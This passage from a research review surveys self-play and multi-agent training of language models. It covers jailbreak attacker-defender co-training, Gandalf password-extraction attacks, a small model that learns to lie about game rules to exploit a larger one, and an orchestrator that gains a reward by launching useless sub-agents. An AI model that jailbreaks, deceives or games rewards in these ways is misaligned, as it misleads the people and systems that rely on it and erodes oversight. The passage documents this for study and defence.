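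The researchers then ran the method for many rounds from 96 starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written ones. On average, winners from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of the human-written warriors, though Kumar and colleagues show the averages only in a graph. One winner that they chose as an example beat 80% of the human-written warriors and beat or tied with 85%, about three times the average for a specialist.

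A generalist that scores well against human-written warriors may still be easy to exploit. The single-round search found a way to beat or tie almost every human-written warrior, but Kumar and colleagues do not report running it against their finished generalists.

Making each new warrior face up to ten earlier winners, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of three-warrior cycles by 77%. Average performance against human-written warriors improved even when new warriors faced only the latest winner. That setup still differed from the simplest kind of self-play, because every round's search started with the code of all the earlier winners, so old strategies were still available.

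Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the human-written warriors, and these profiles grew more similar across runs, while the code did not. They compare this to how eyes evolved separately in insects and mammals. The trend is weak and appears only in averages over many runs. It is consistent with the claim by Czarnecki and colleagues that styles of play become fewer as skill increases. But even the example warrior lost to about 15% of the human-written ones, so these runs provide little evidence about the best possible play.

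### Pursuit games and password games

*Digital Red Queen* builds partly on *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), in which a language model writes programs for both sides of a contest, improving each side against the other. The simplest version keeps one program per side. Another collects varied programs regardless of quality, and a third keeps a varied collection but replaces a program when a similar one does better.

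The first test was a chase in which the pursuer moves faster but can't turn sharply. The language model wrote a wide range of programs, including some that predicted the opponent's path and some that searched through possible future moves. The best pursuers were at least as good as those written by people. But the model also wrote good pursuers without information about how earlier ones had performed, probably because its training data already contained many suitable methods.

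The second test, Gandalf, was less familiar. A language model holds a secret password, and an attacking program tries to get it. The game has seven levels of defence. Levels 3 and 4 check the model's responses, levels 5 and 6 check the attacker's requests, and level 7 combines all four checks. In the median run of the third version, the best attackers won 70% of their games against level 3, 70% against level 4, 100% against level 5 and 90% against level 6. Without information about earlier results, the model's attackers never got past level 5.

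No attacker beat level 7. Attackers that disguised their requests usually got a response that revealed the password openly, which the response checks would catch. Attackers that obtained the password in a hidden form made requests that were too obvious. These attackers were specialists too, and the search did not produce a program that combined their tricks.

Dharna and colleagues then had the model write new defences, which also had to answer harmless questions correctly. Within ten attempts, it produced defences that stopped all 18 of the successful attackers they had saved. They suggest that automated self-play could close loopholes as soon as it finds them. But the 18 attackers did not adapt to the new defences, so the test shows that the model can repair known weaknesses but does not show whether new attackers would find others.

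### Training a model against its own attacks

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but people can often get round this by rewording a request, which is called jailbreaking. Developers usually respond by collecting successful jailbreaks and training the chatbot to refuse them. Co-training instead uses an attacker model that keeps searching for new jailbreaks while the chatbot learns to resist them.

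*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious. As the defender, it responds to the rewritten requests without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate classifier then judges each request and response.

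The defender's reward has two parts. One depends on whether the response is harmful, and the other on whether the defender was right to answer or refuse. If each part counts for 1 point, the totals are:

| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
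| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The attacker also receives a reward if the rewritten request matches the original in being harmful or harmless, and both sides receive a reward for using the required format.

Because some requests are harmless, a defender that refuses everything scores lower than a perfect one. If half of the requests are harmless, a perfect defender averages 2 points with these weights, one that refuses everything averages 1, and one that complies with every request averages 0. A defender that is much too cautious therefore still scores higher than one that is much too obliging.

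Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of the idealised game would be safe. If some request produced a harmful response, the attacker could use it every time, and the defender would do better by always refusing. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, object that this guarantees safety only on average. They use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender responds as well as possible to every request, including those the attacker never makes. Neither proof shows that training reaches such an equilibrium, and Wen and colleagues say theirs is generally impossible to compute exactly for large language models.

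### Gains over training on fixed attacks

To find out whether a learning attacker helps, Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. Both methods also included ordinary helpful answers to preserve the quality of conversation. The table gives the percentage of attack prompts that produced a harmful answer in two standard tests:

| Model | WildJailbreak: original | Fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam | HarmBench: original | Fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
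|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 87 | 66 | 54 | 27 | 19 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86 | 57 | 49 | 28 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 74 | 51 | 37 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 68 | 26 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 14 |

Both kinds of training made the models much safer. Self-RedTeam had a clear advantage on WildJailbreak, but its attacker rewrote plain requests from that same collection. On HarmBench, the advantage was small or absent.

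The side effects of safety training varied by model. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 97% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 99%, and its score for following instructions rose slightly. Llama's rate fell from 98% to 94%, and its instruction score fell from 24.7 to 21.4. When the researchers left the private reasoning and the ordinary helpful answers out of the training, Llama answered only 53% of these requests.

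Leaving out only the helpful answers made the larger Qwen model safer, with harmful answers on WildJailbreak falling from 37% to 27%. But its instruction score dropped to 21.0, compared with 36.9 for the original model. Training on fixed attacks without helpful answers lowered the score almost as much, so the learning attacker was probably not the main cause of the drop.

### Separate attackers and defenders

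Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that one model should not play both attacker and defender, because a good attacker has to be able to produce harmful text, which a good defender must not do. They also object to giving the attacker the exact opposite of the defender's reward. The attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about harmful requests. A task-setter that wins by making a maze impossible to solve causes a similar problem.

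The AdvGame method trains two models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker gains when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful, so gibberish no longer counts as a success. A judge compares two responses and picks the better one instead of scoring each one.

AdvGame training reduced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of harmful answers from 70% to 9% on WildJailbreak and from 32% to 5% on HarmBench. A Llama model improved by similar amounts, but the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered fell from 99% to 70%. General knowledge hardly changed in either model. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama with Self-RedTeam themselves, it answered 73% of these suspicious-looking requests. Liu and colleagues report 94%, but the two groups used different judges, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

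Training the attacker helped in AdvGame, but how the judge scored responses mattered more. When the attacker learned only to write in the correct format, Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose from 9% to 17% on WildJailbreak and hardly changed on HarmBench. When the judge scored responses one at a time, the rate rose to 31% on WildJailbreak and 14% on HarmBench.

The attacker's strength matters too. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that when both sides started untrained, the defender dominated because weak attacks are easy to deflect, so they trained the attacker alone first. The defender's early dominance resembles the disengagement that Cartlidge and Bullock studied. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter defenders against attackers of two sizes. The defender trained against the larger attacker gave harmful answers to 21% of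 WildJailbreak's attacks, compared with 32% for the one trained against the smaller attacker, but it also answered fewer harmless requests (89% compared with 96%). A stronger attacker may therefore make a defender safer partly by making it more cautious.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

A defender can learn only from the attacks it faces, and attackers tend to converge on a few tactics. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. In Self-RedTeam, where the defender learns too, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks, which suggests that training the defender alongside the attacker keeps the attacks varied.

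Longer training may undo this benefit. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed attackers through 24 updates and measured how different their attacks on the same topic were, with the untrained attacker's variety set to 1:

| | After 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender also learns | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Defender stays fixed | 0.50 | 0.52 |

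When the defender was also learning, the attacks were more varied than at the start from the third to the ninth update, so in a shorter experiment co-training would have seemed to preserve variety. By the end, more than 80% of this attacker's training attacks began with the same four words.

The reward is the most likely cause. The attacker was rewarded only for success, and from the first update, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general, so each update made similar attacks more common. Despite the repetition, 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded in the last few rounds against a defender that was learning from them. However, Tava ran each condition only once. The defender's updates were also short, and a defender with more training might have stopped the most common attack and forced the attacker to change.

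Bullwinkel and colleagues also saw attacks become less varied, and suspect this is why their defenders improved less on a collection of jailbreaks written in a different style. Two methods for keeping a model's choice of words varied did not solve the problem. The team suggests rewarding the attacker for trying new strategies, but did not test this.

### Would a new attacker succeed?

Researchers exposed KataGo's weaknesses by freezing the finished program and training a new adversary against it. Liu, Paulus, Bullwinkel, Tava and their colleagues do not report such a test of their co-trained defenders in their main results, so their experiments do not show that the defenders would resist an attacker trained specifically to beat them.

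Two of the groups did use existing jailbreaking methods that revise their prompts according to the target's responses. One of these, PAIR, succeeded against AdvGame's Qwen defender 7% of the time, compared with 45% before training. Another, which uses the model's internal calculations and can produce unreadable text, still succeeded 25% of the time. AdvGame was not designed to stop such text. Against Self-RedTeam's three Qwen defenders, a method that spreads an attack over several messages achieved 62% to 80% of the harmful goals tested, compared with 76% to 88% before training.

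Paulus and colleagues also tested their Qwen defender against the attacker it had trained alongside. Given ten attempts per request, the attacker succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 56% against the original model. But the defender had practised most against this attacker, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do against new ones. In Go, a victim that could stop most of the attacks it had trained against still lost to a newly trained adversary.

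Bullwinkel and colleagues came closest to the missing test by training attackers against GPT-4.1, a finished commercial model that did not change during the experiment. With up to five messages per attempt, their best attacker got harmful answers for about 90% of requests. It also succeeded for 82% to 93% of requests against three other models it had not trained against. A small model can therefore learn to defeat ordinary safety training, and keeping the target private may not prevent this. The results do not show how a co-trained defender would do, because none of the four targets had gone through the researchers' co-training.

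Unlike a Go program, a language model can always defend itself by refusing to answer. A full test would therefore need to reward the new attacker for provoking refusals of harmless requests as well as for obtaining harmful answers. Otherwise, a defender could pass by refusing everything.

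## Language models trained for their own reward learn to exploit cooperative ones

In the safety experiments, researchers rewarded one model for attacking another. Language models can also learn to exploit others when each is trained only to raise its own score. Piche and colleagues tested this in three social dilemmas, each with two players and ten rounds.

The first game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Language models have probably read a lot about this game, so the researchers left out its name and called the two moves A and B. In the second game, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to a player, and both players can see all the values. They state at the same time how many of each they want, without discussing it first. The third game, Trust-and-Split, has only one kind of item, but the values are hidden and the players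 can talk.

### One round of Trust-and-Split

1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands are always different. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other.
2. Each player sends one message, which can say anything. The players alternate who goes first.
3. Both players state at the same time how many of the ten coins they want.
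4. If the requests add up to ten or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests.
5. The game reveals both hands and both requests, so any lie about a hand comes out before the next round.

The players earn the most in total if they are honest and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins. That player gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, but each has the winning hand about half the time, so both average 50. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 points with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one, for an average of 27.5.

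### How the models became greedy

Piche and colleagues trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against itself and was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to raise each player's own score. Every model family ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started out more cooperative but became greedy during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while before falling back to it.

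In Trust-and-Split, the trained models reported their hands truthfully but still requested all ten coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because the other player was going to request all ten regardless of what they reported.

For comparison, the researchers trained another set of agents to raise the two players' combined score. These agents learned to cooperate. The table shows what an agent earned per round in Trust-and-Split:

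| | With a cooperator | With a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Greedy agent | 50.6 | 27.5 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which a greedy agent paired with a cooperator earns only 0.7 points more than another cooperator would, while its partner loses 32.4. An agent trained only on its own score has no reason to give up that small gain to spare its partner the loss. Training on the combined score also fails, because it produces agents that keep cooperating with partners who exploit them.

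### A small model that exploits a larger one

Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to earn as much as possible in Trust-and-Split against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. The smaller model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger one. Averaged over three runs, its score kept rising while GPT-OSS-120B's fell.

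The exploiter sometimes lied about the rules. For example, when it held scissors and both players knew that GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and should get them. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. In one game, which the researchers include as a transcript, it reasoned about the arithmetic and did not consider that the other player might be lying. Since the game allowed any message, the exploiter was an adversarial policy, like the ones that beat KataGo.

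The researchers found the same pattern with GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, although exploitation took about 150 steps to appear and they could afford only one run. Both victims used a low reasoning setting. A model that reasoned for longer might notice such a simple lie, so these results are weak evidence about how the same models would do at higher settings. However, the attack took only about 56 hours on one graphics processor and about $300 in fees for access to GPT-5 nano.

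### Advantage Alignment

LOLA takes too much computation to use on language models, so Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that changes only how strongly training encourages each action.

An action's advantage is how much better a player does after taking it than the player would do on average from the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For player 1 in round t, Advantage Alignment replaces the ordinary advantage A¹ₜ with

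A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ × (sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ)

Here A²ₜ is the other player's advantage in the same round, β sets the strength of the new term, and γ is slightly below 1, so recent rounds count more than older ones. The sum measures how well player 1 has been doing lately. Training encourages actions that help the other player when the sum is positive and actions that hurt them when it is negative.

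Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +4 for its partner, and a greedy move has the opposite effects. With the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the two moves get these weights in the third round:

| | Generous move | Greedy move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | −1 | +1 |
| Advantage Alignment, after two rounds with an advantage of +1 | +2.1 | −2.1 |
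| Advantage Alignment, after two rounds with an advantage of −1 | −4.1 | +4.1 |

The agent learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment, much as tit-for-tat does. The formula comes from assuming that the other player tends to choose the actions with the highest long-term value. An agent can then influence its partner's choices by making cooperation more valuable to it.

If the strength β is too small, the agents become greedy as before. If it is too large, they can increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Training also requires the other player's rewards, but the finished agent can play without them.

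Piche and colleagues trained agents this way from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the agent's average score per round and then its partner's:

| Partner | Trust-and-Split | Hats, books and balls |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent trained this way | 41.6, 41.6 | 109.8, 109.8 |
| Cooperator | 44.9, 37.1 | 134, 102.7 |
| Greedy agent | 26.2, 30.0 | 82.0, 86.5 |

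The agents lost only slightly to greedy partners, but they also exploited partners that always cooperated, so they are better described as reciprocal than kind.

In a harder test, the researchers froze the trained Advantage Alignment agents and checked whether new agents could learn to exploit them in Trust-and-Split. The new agents were trained with the same ordinary method as the agents that had exploited GPT-OSS-120B, but they ended up cooperating. The payoffs in the table help explain why, since greedy agents earned only 30.0 against the Advantage Alignment agents, while cooperators earned 37.1.

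Most of the safety experiments lacked such a test. But all the new learners used the same learning method, so a different attacker might still succeed, as happened in Go.

### Which parts mattered, and where the method failed

The full training method had two other components. In half of its games, an agent faced a stored earlier version of itself. The researchers also ran groups of games with the same random events, such as the same hands, and compared each result with the average of the others in its group. This removed most of the luck of the deal from the advantages. They then left out one component at a time, with three runs for each version:

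| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Hats, books and balls | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without stored opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing matched games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents became greedy in every run, even though they still met stored opponents. Stored opponents helped AlphaStar remember how to beat old strategies, but forgetting is not the main problem in a social dilemma. An agent that treats its opponents as fixed can do well by being greedy against both old and new versions of them.

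A different kind of variety did lead to cooperation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, which used small sequence models instead of large language models. Each learner played half of its prisoner's dilemma games against another learner and half against simple strategies drawn at random, and had to work out from the moves what kind of opponent it faced. The learners ended up cooperating, but they defected when the researchers removed the simple opponents or told them at the start who they were playing. Either change removed the need to adapt during a game, so the learners no longer developed the mutual extortion that leads to cooperation.

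Advantage Alignment was not reliable even with Qwen. In both Trust-and-Split and the item-splitting game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. The failed runs developed a mismatch between the probabilities the model used to generate text and those the training software calculated for the same text. The mismatch led to bad updates, and the models increasingly failed to follow the required format.

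The researchers also tried the method on a 7-billion-parameter model from another family, Olmo 3, without adjusting the settings. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Better settings might fix this, but so far the positive results cover only one model family.

Instructing an untrained Qwen model to play tit-for-tat was not enough either. The model roughly followed that strategy in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the other two games.

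### Steering another model's learning

Advantage Alignment is designed to produce cooperation that others cannot exploit, but opponent shaping can also be used to benefit one side alone. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tested both uses with ShapeLLM, a method related to M-FOS. The shaper and its opponent were both copies of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They played games of 20 rounds, and the opponent updated its policy after every game. The shaper updated once every five games and, as in M-FOS, learned from its total score across those games. It also received a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred.

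In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners both defected and earned 1 each. A shaper earned 3.96, close to the maximum, while its opponent earned 0.10, less than it would have got by always defecting. The shaper did this by sharply reducing its own cooperation, then holding it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reducing it slowly again. Perhaps the opponent did not recover because a model that nearly always cooperates gets little evidence that defecting would earn more.

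Giving an ordinary learner a similar record did not enable it to shape its opponent, so the longer memory did not explain the effect. Shapers also succeeded against opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, although they first had to spend longer encouraging the less cooperative ones.

The same method helped both players in a stag hunt, a game in which hunting a stag together gives the highest reward but hunting a hare alone is safer. Two ordinary learners usually ended up hunting hares and averaged 1.30 each. When one player was a shaper, both hunted stags and earned 3.96. The shaper was maximising only its own reward, but the outcome that was best for it was also best for its opponent.

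These experiments show that one language model can steer another's training through its moves alone, without knowing how the other learns. However, the models were small, each game had only two players with two moves each, and each action was a single symbol. Shaping requires an opponent that keeps learning from its interactions. A model that is no longer being trained can still be exploited, but it cannot be shaped this way unless it adapts within a conversation.

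### Bargaining with larger models

Larger models have since learned to bargain for their own profit. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters against a fixed seller. The buyer knew its own budget but not the seller's cost. When a deal was possible, its reward was the share of the gap between the two that it kept:

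reward = (budget − price) / (budget − cost)

The buyer model received no reward without a deal and was penalized for offering more than its budget. It first learned to open with very low offers, which led to deadlock, and then to make concessions and use more persuasion. In one example with a budget of $56, the untrained model offered $50 at once and ended up at $56, while the trained one opened at $10 and paid $30.

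On new products, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 in the same role at a high reasoning setting. Its advantage carried over to a GPT-5.4 seller it had not faced in training, against which it scored 0.41 and the GPT-5.4 buyer scored 0.18. But it closed only 75% of the possible deals with that seller, compared with 91% for the GPT-5.4 buyer, so its tougher bargaining also prevented some trades that would have benefited both sides.

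Bargaining over several terms leaves more room for mutual gain. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) had sellers and buyers negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms. The two sides wanted opposite things on some terms, such as price. On others, each side had its own preferred option, and both could gain by giving way on the terms they cared about less. The researchers trained Gemma 4 sellers with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters to maximise their own benefit against frozen GPT models, then tested the sellers with two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

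The same selfish reward produced quite different amounts of exploitation depending on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. At the standard rate, the buyers' losses equalled 88% of the gain for the 12-billion-parameter seller and 93% for the 31-billion-parameter one, so training had mostly taught these sellers to take value from the buyer. At three times that rate, the figures were 55% and 48%, so about half of the sellers' gains came from deals that were worth more to the two sides combined. The researchers trained each seller only once at each rate, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

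At ten times the standard rate, the smallest seller came to resemble an exploiter of one family of models. All of its gain came at the buyers' expense. It had trained with earlier GPT models, and it did much better against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5. A test with only one buyer could therefore have misrepresented its skill.

A seller can also exploit having several possible buyers. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave one seller a limited number of messages to divide among several buyers, who could not see each other's conversations. Untrained models tended to focus on the highest bidder so far. The trained seller learned to test more buyers and find those with larger budgets, and it earned substantially more than leading commercial models. Only the seller learned, so the experiment does not show how buyers would respond if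 they could adapt too.

### More than two agents

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends Advantage Alignment to larger groups by adding one term for each other player. Each term multiplies that player's advantage by the same sum of the agent's own past advantages, so the update does not distinguish the partner who caused a bad result from those who had nothing to do with it. An agent might still learn from their past moves to treat them differently, but this formula does not directly encourage it.

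Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, studied six-player games without changing any model's parameters. In each of 20 rounds, players could contribute points to a shared pot, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally, so a player who contributed 1 point got back only 0.25. Players could also spend points to punish one another. Three players followed written rules telling them to cooperate, and the other three followed rules telling them to free-ride. A language model rewrote the two sets of rules in turn over 30 generations, and selection favoured rules that raised their own group's score.

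The cooperators' score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and the free-riders' from 0.18 to 0.78. The score mainly rewarded use of the shared pot and could not exceed 0.8. Both groups came close to that limit, which suggests that the free-riders' rules changed to favour contributing, not that free-riding scored as well as cooperation. When the researchers instead rewarded the free-riders' rules only for lowering the cooperators' score, the cooperators averaged 0.20.

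Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, trained a much larger population in a simplified model of New York City. In it, 150 agents tried to reach destinations, while 100 others tried to persuade them to take routes past billboards, which earned advertising revenue. The travellers did not know which agents were persuaders. Both kinds started from the same 4-billion-parameter language model. After each of ten simulation rounds, the researchers labelled examples of behaviour as desirable or undesirable and used them to update the agents.

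The share of travellers who reached their destinations rose from 46.0% to 57.3%. But even in the safest round, 70.7% of travellers passed a billboard at some point, and a different round had the most arrivals. Travellers also became more willing to follow good advice from one another, so they were not just learning to distrust everyone.

In every round, travellers refused more than 90% of direct suggestions to go to a billboard, so Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the harm was delayed or indirect. For example, a persuader might send a traveller to a harmless place from which a billboard is hard to avoid. However, the 70.7% figure includes every traveller who passed a billboard for any reason, so some of those visits may have had nothing to do with persuasion. It was also hard to tell which detours resulted from manipulation. When three language models rated a sample of journeys,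 their ratings agreed fairly well on how directly a traveller had headed for its destination, but much less on whether it had resisted manipulation.

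## Teams with a shared reward: agents that leave the work to others

Agents trained only for their own reward have an incentive to take from their partners. Rewarding every member equally for the team's result removes that incentive, but then a member that leaves the work to the others gets the same reward as they do.

### How little a shared reward reveals

Suppose two agents answer questions together, and each gets 1 point when the team's answer is right. Their chance of being right depends on how many of them work:

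| Agents working | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| Both | 90% |
| One | 80% |
| Neither | 10% |

If its partner works, an idle agent still gets the full reward 80% of the time, and making an effort raises that only to 90%. Each reward is either 0 or 1, so chance easily hides this difference. The agent needs about 100 attempts with effort and 100 without before the difference is twice its standard error. An agent working alone, whose effort raised its chance of reward from 10% to 80%, would need only about two of each.

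Idling doesn't benefit the agent here, so if it idles, the cause is a poor training signal. An agent that learned perfectly would work.

Now suppose that an agent loses 0.15 points by working. When its partner works, the agent earns 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 by working too, and 0.8 by idling. It therefore does better by idling, even though its effort would add 0.1 to each agent's reward, or 0.2 in total. The idle agent is a parasite in the strict sense, because it depends on its partner's work and would earn only 0.1 if the partner idled as well, much as Tierra's parasites could not reproduce without a neighbour's copying code. Better learning would not solve this problem, because idling is the agent's best response.

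### A reasoning agent that stopped reasoning

ReMA trains two language-model agents to solve mathematics problems together. A planning agent breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. They take turns until they reach an answer. Both agents are the same model with different instructions. Training gives every turn the same credit, based only on whether the final answer is right.

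Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that the trained reasoning agent often returned a blank response or only copied or summarised what the planner had written. This surprised them because they had expected training to discourage blank responses, which can mislead everything that follows.

The researchers measured a turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to its text and comparing the model's predictions for the next turn with and without it. If the predictions hardly changed, the turn had contributed little. Under ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. On 500 test problems, the trained pair scored 74.4%, compared with 75.0% for the untrained pair. Instructions not to give trivial responses raised the score to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent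 still had less influence than before training.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to part of the training objective, which divides each conversation's contribution by its number of rounds. Suppose two conversations begin the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two rounds and the other in four. Each round of the shorter one gets a weight of 1/2, and each round of the longer one gets 1/4. Training therefore pushes the model twice as hard towards the choice that led to the shorter conversation. Early in training, conversations with blank or copied responses tended to be shorter, so the objective favoured them.

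This explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues say that the bias also favours shorter conversations when both answers are wrong, but the division increases the penalty per round when a short conversation fails. The bias therefore favours short conversations only when the answers are correct. In addition, removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it.

Their full method, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

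- It removes the division by the number of rounds.
- It adds a small bonus for turns that influence the next turn, averaged over similar turns in other conversations to reduce the effect of wording.
- It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward if ignoring the old work makes the model more confident in a right final answer or less confident in a wrong one.

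The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on seven sets of mathematics problems:

| | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Pair trained with ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Single model trained alone | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Pair trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

ReMA helped on average, but a single trained model did better than its pair. Dr. MAMR's pair outperformed the single model. On four of the problem sets, the smaller model averaged 50.0% with the full method, 47.2% without restarts, 45.0% with the division restored and 43.6% without the influence bonus. Some of the gain may come from extra data, since the model first learned to restart by training on examples prepared with GPT-4o's help. The influence bonus also has a weakness, because a misleading turn can be just as influential as a helpful one.

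The lazy reasoning agent and the planner learned a poor division of labour. The reasoning agent is not a parasite in the strict sense, because it shares its parameters and reward with the planner and gets no extra reward for a blank turn.

### Sub-agents launched for a bonus

In some systems, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among many sub-agents. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys how researchers train such teams and lists free-riding among the recurring failures. Other failures arise when designers reward a sign of useful work instead of the work itself. Agents make needless tool calls if each successful call earns a reward, and write longer messages if a judge scores them. An orchestrator that earns a bonus for parallel work may launch sub-agents that do nothing useful.

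Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, describes this last problem in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents. During training, its orchestrator received the reward

λ₁ × (launching sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

Without the launch bonus, an orchestrator may settle into doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. But the bonus creates an incentive to launch many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task, which is called spurious parallelism. The bonus for finished subtasks is meant to prevent that. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only the result is rewarded.

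Training also limits the number of critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and then launches three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 20 steps, for a total of 21 critical steps. Adding a useless sub-agent that runs for 5 steps leaves the total at 21, but splitting the 20-step job into two of 10 steps reduces it to 13. Useless sub-agents therefore don't lower the total, but they raise it only if one of them is the slowest in its stage, even though they all use computation. An orchestrator could probably also collect the bonus for finished subtasks by assigning trivial ones, so phasing out the bonuses is the more important safeguard.

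Moonshot trains only the orchestrator and keeps the sub-agents frozen, so it doesn't have to work out which sub-agent deserves credit. However, the sub-agents can't learn to work better together. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* describes the same approach for the next version. Zhang notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training, so it is hard to judge how much each part helped.

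The number of sub-agents an orchestrator runs at once is also a poor measure of how well it divides work. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running a moderate number.

Spurious parallelism also isn't parasitism, because the orchestrator exploits a badly designed reward rather than the work of its sub-agents, which are frozen and gain nothing from being launched.

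### When helping the team is costly

Free-riding in the strict sense requires effort to be costly. Economists use the term moral hazard for situations in which people bear the cost of effort that others cannot easily observe, and so have a reason to do too little. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned Bengt Holmström's 1982 theory of moral hazard in teams into a text game. In the basic version, two agents each have to choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe:

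1. Each agent either answers an unrelated question, worth 0.35 points, or pays 0.10 to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe.
2. An agent that investigated can post an anonymous warning.
3. Each agent makes its choice. The best safe option earns the agent 0.15, and if both agents choose correctly, each gets another 0.50.

If warnings are accurate and agents choose correctly only when warned, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

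| | Partner investigates | Partner answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| Answer the question | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

An agent that leaves the investigating to its partner earns 0.50 while the partner loses 0.10, which is parasitism in the strict sense. With these payoffs, though, both agents do best when both investigate, and neither gains by stopping. The difficulty is trust, as in a stag hunt, because investigating is the better choice only if the partner is at least 90% likely to investigate too. If investigating instead subtracts between 0.15 and 0.30 from an agent's reward, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

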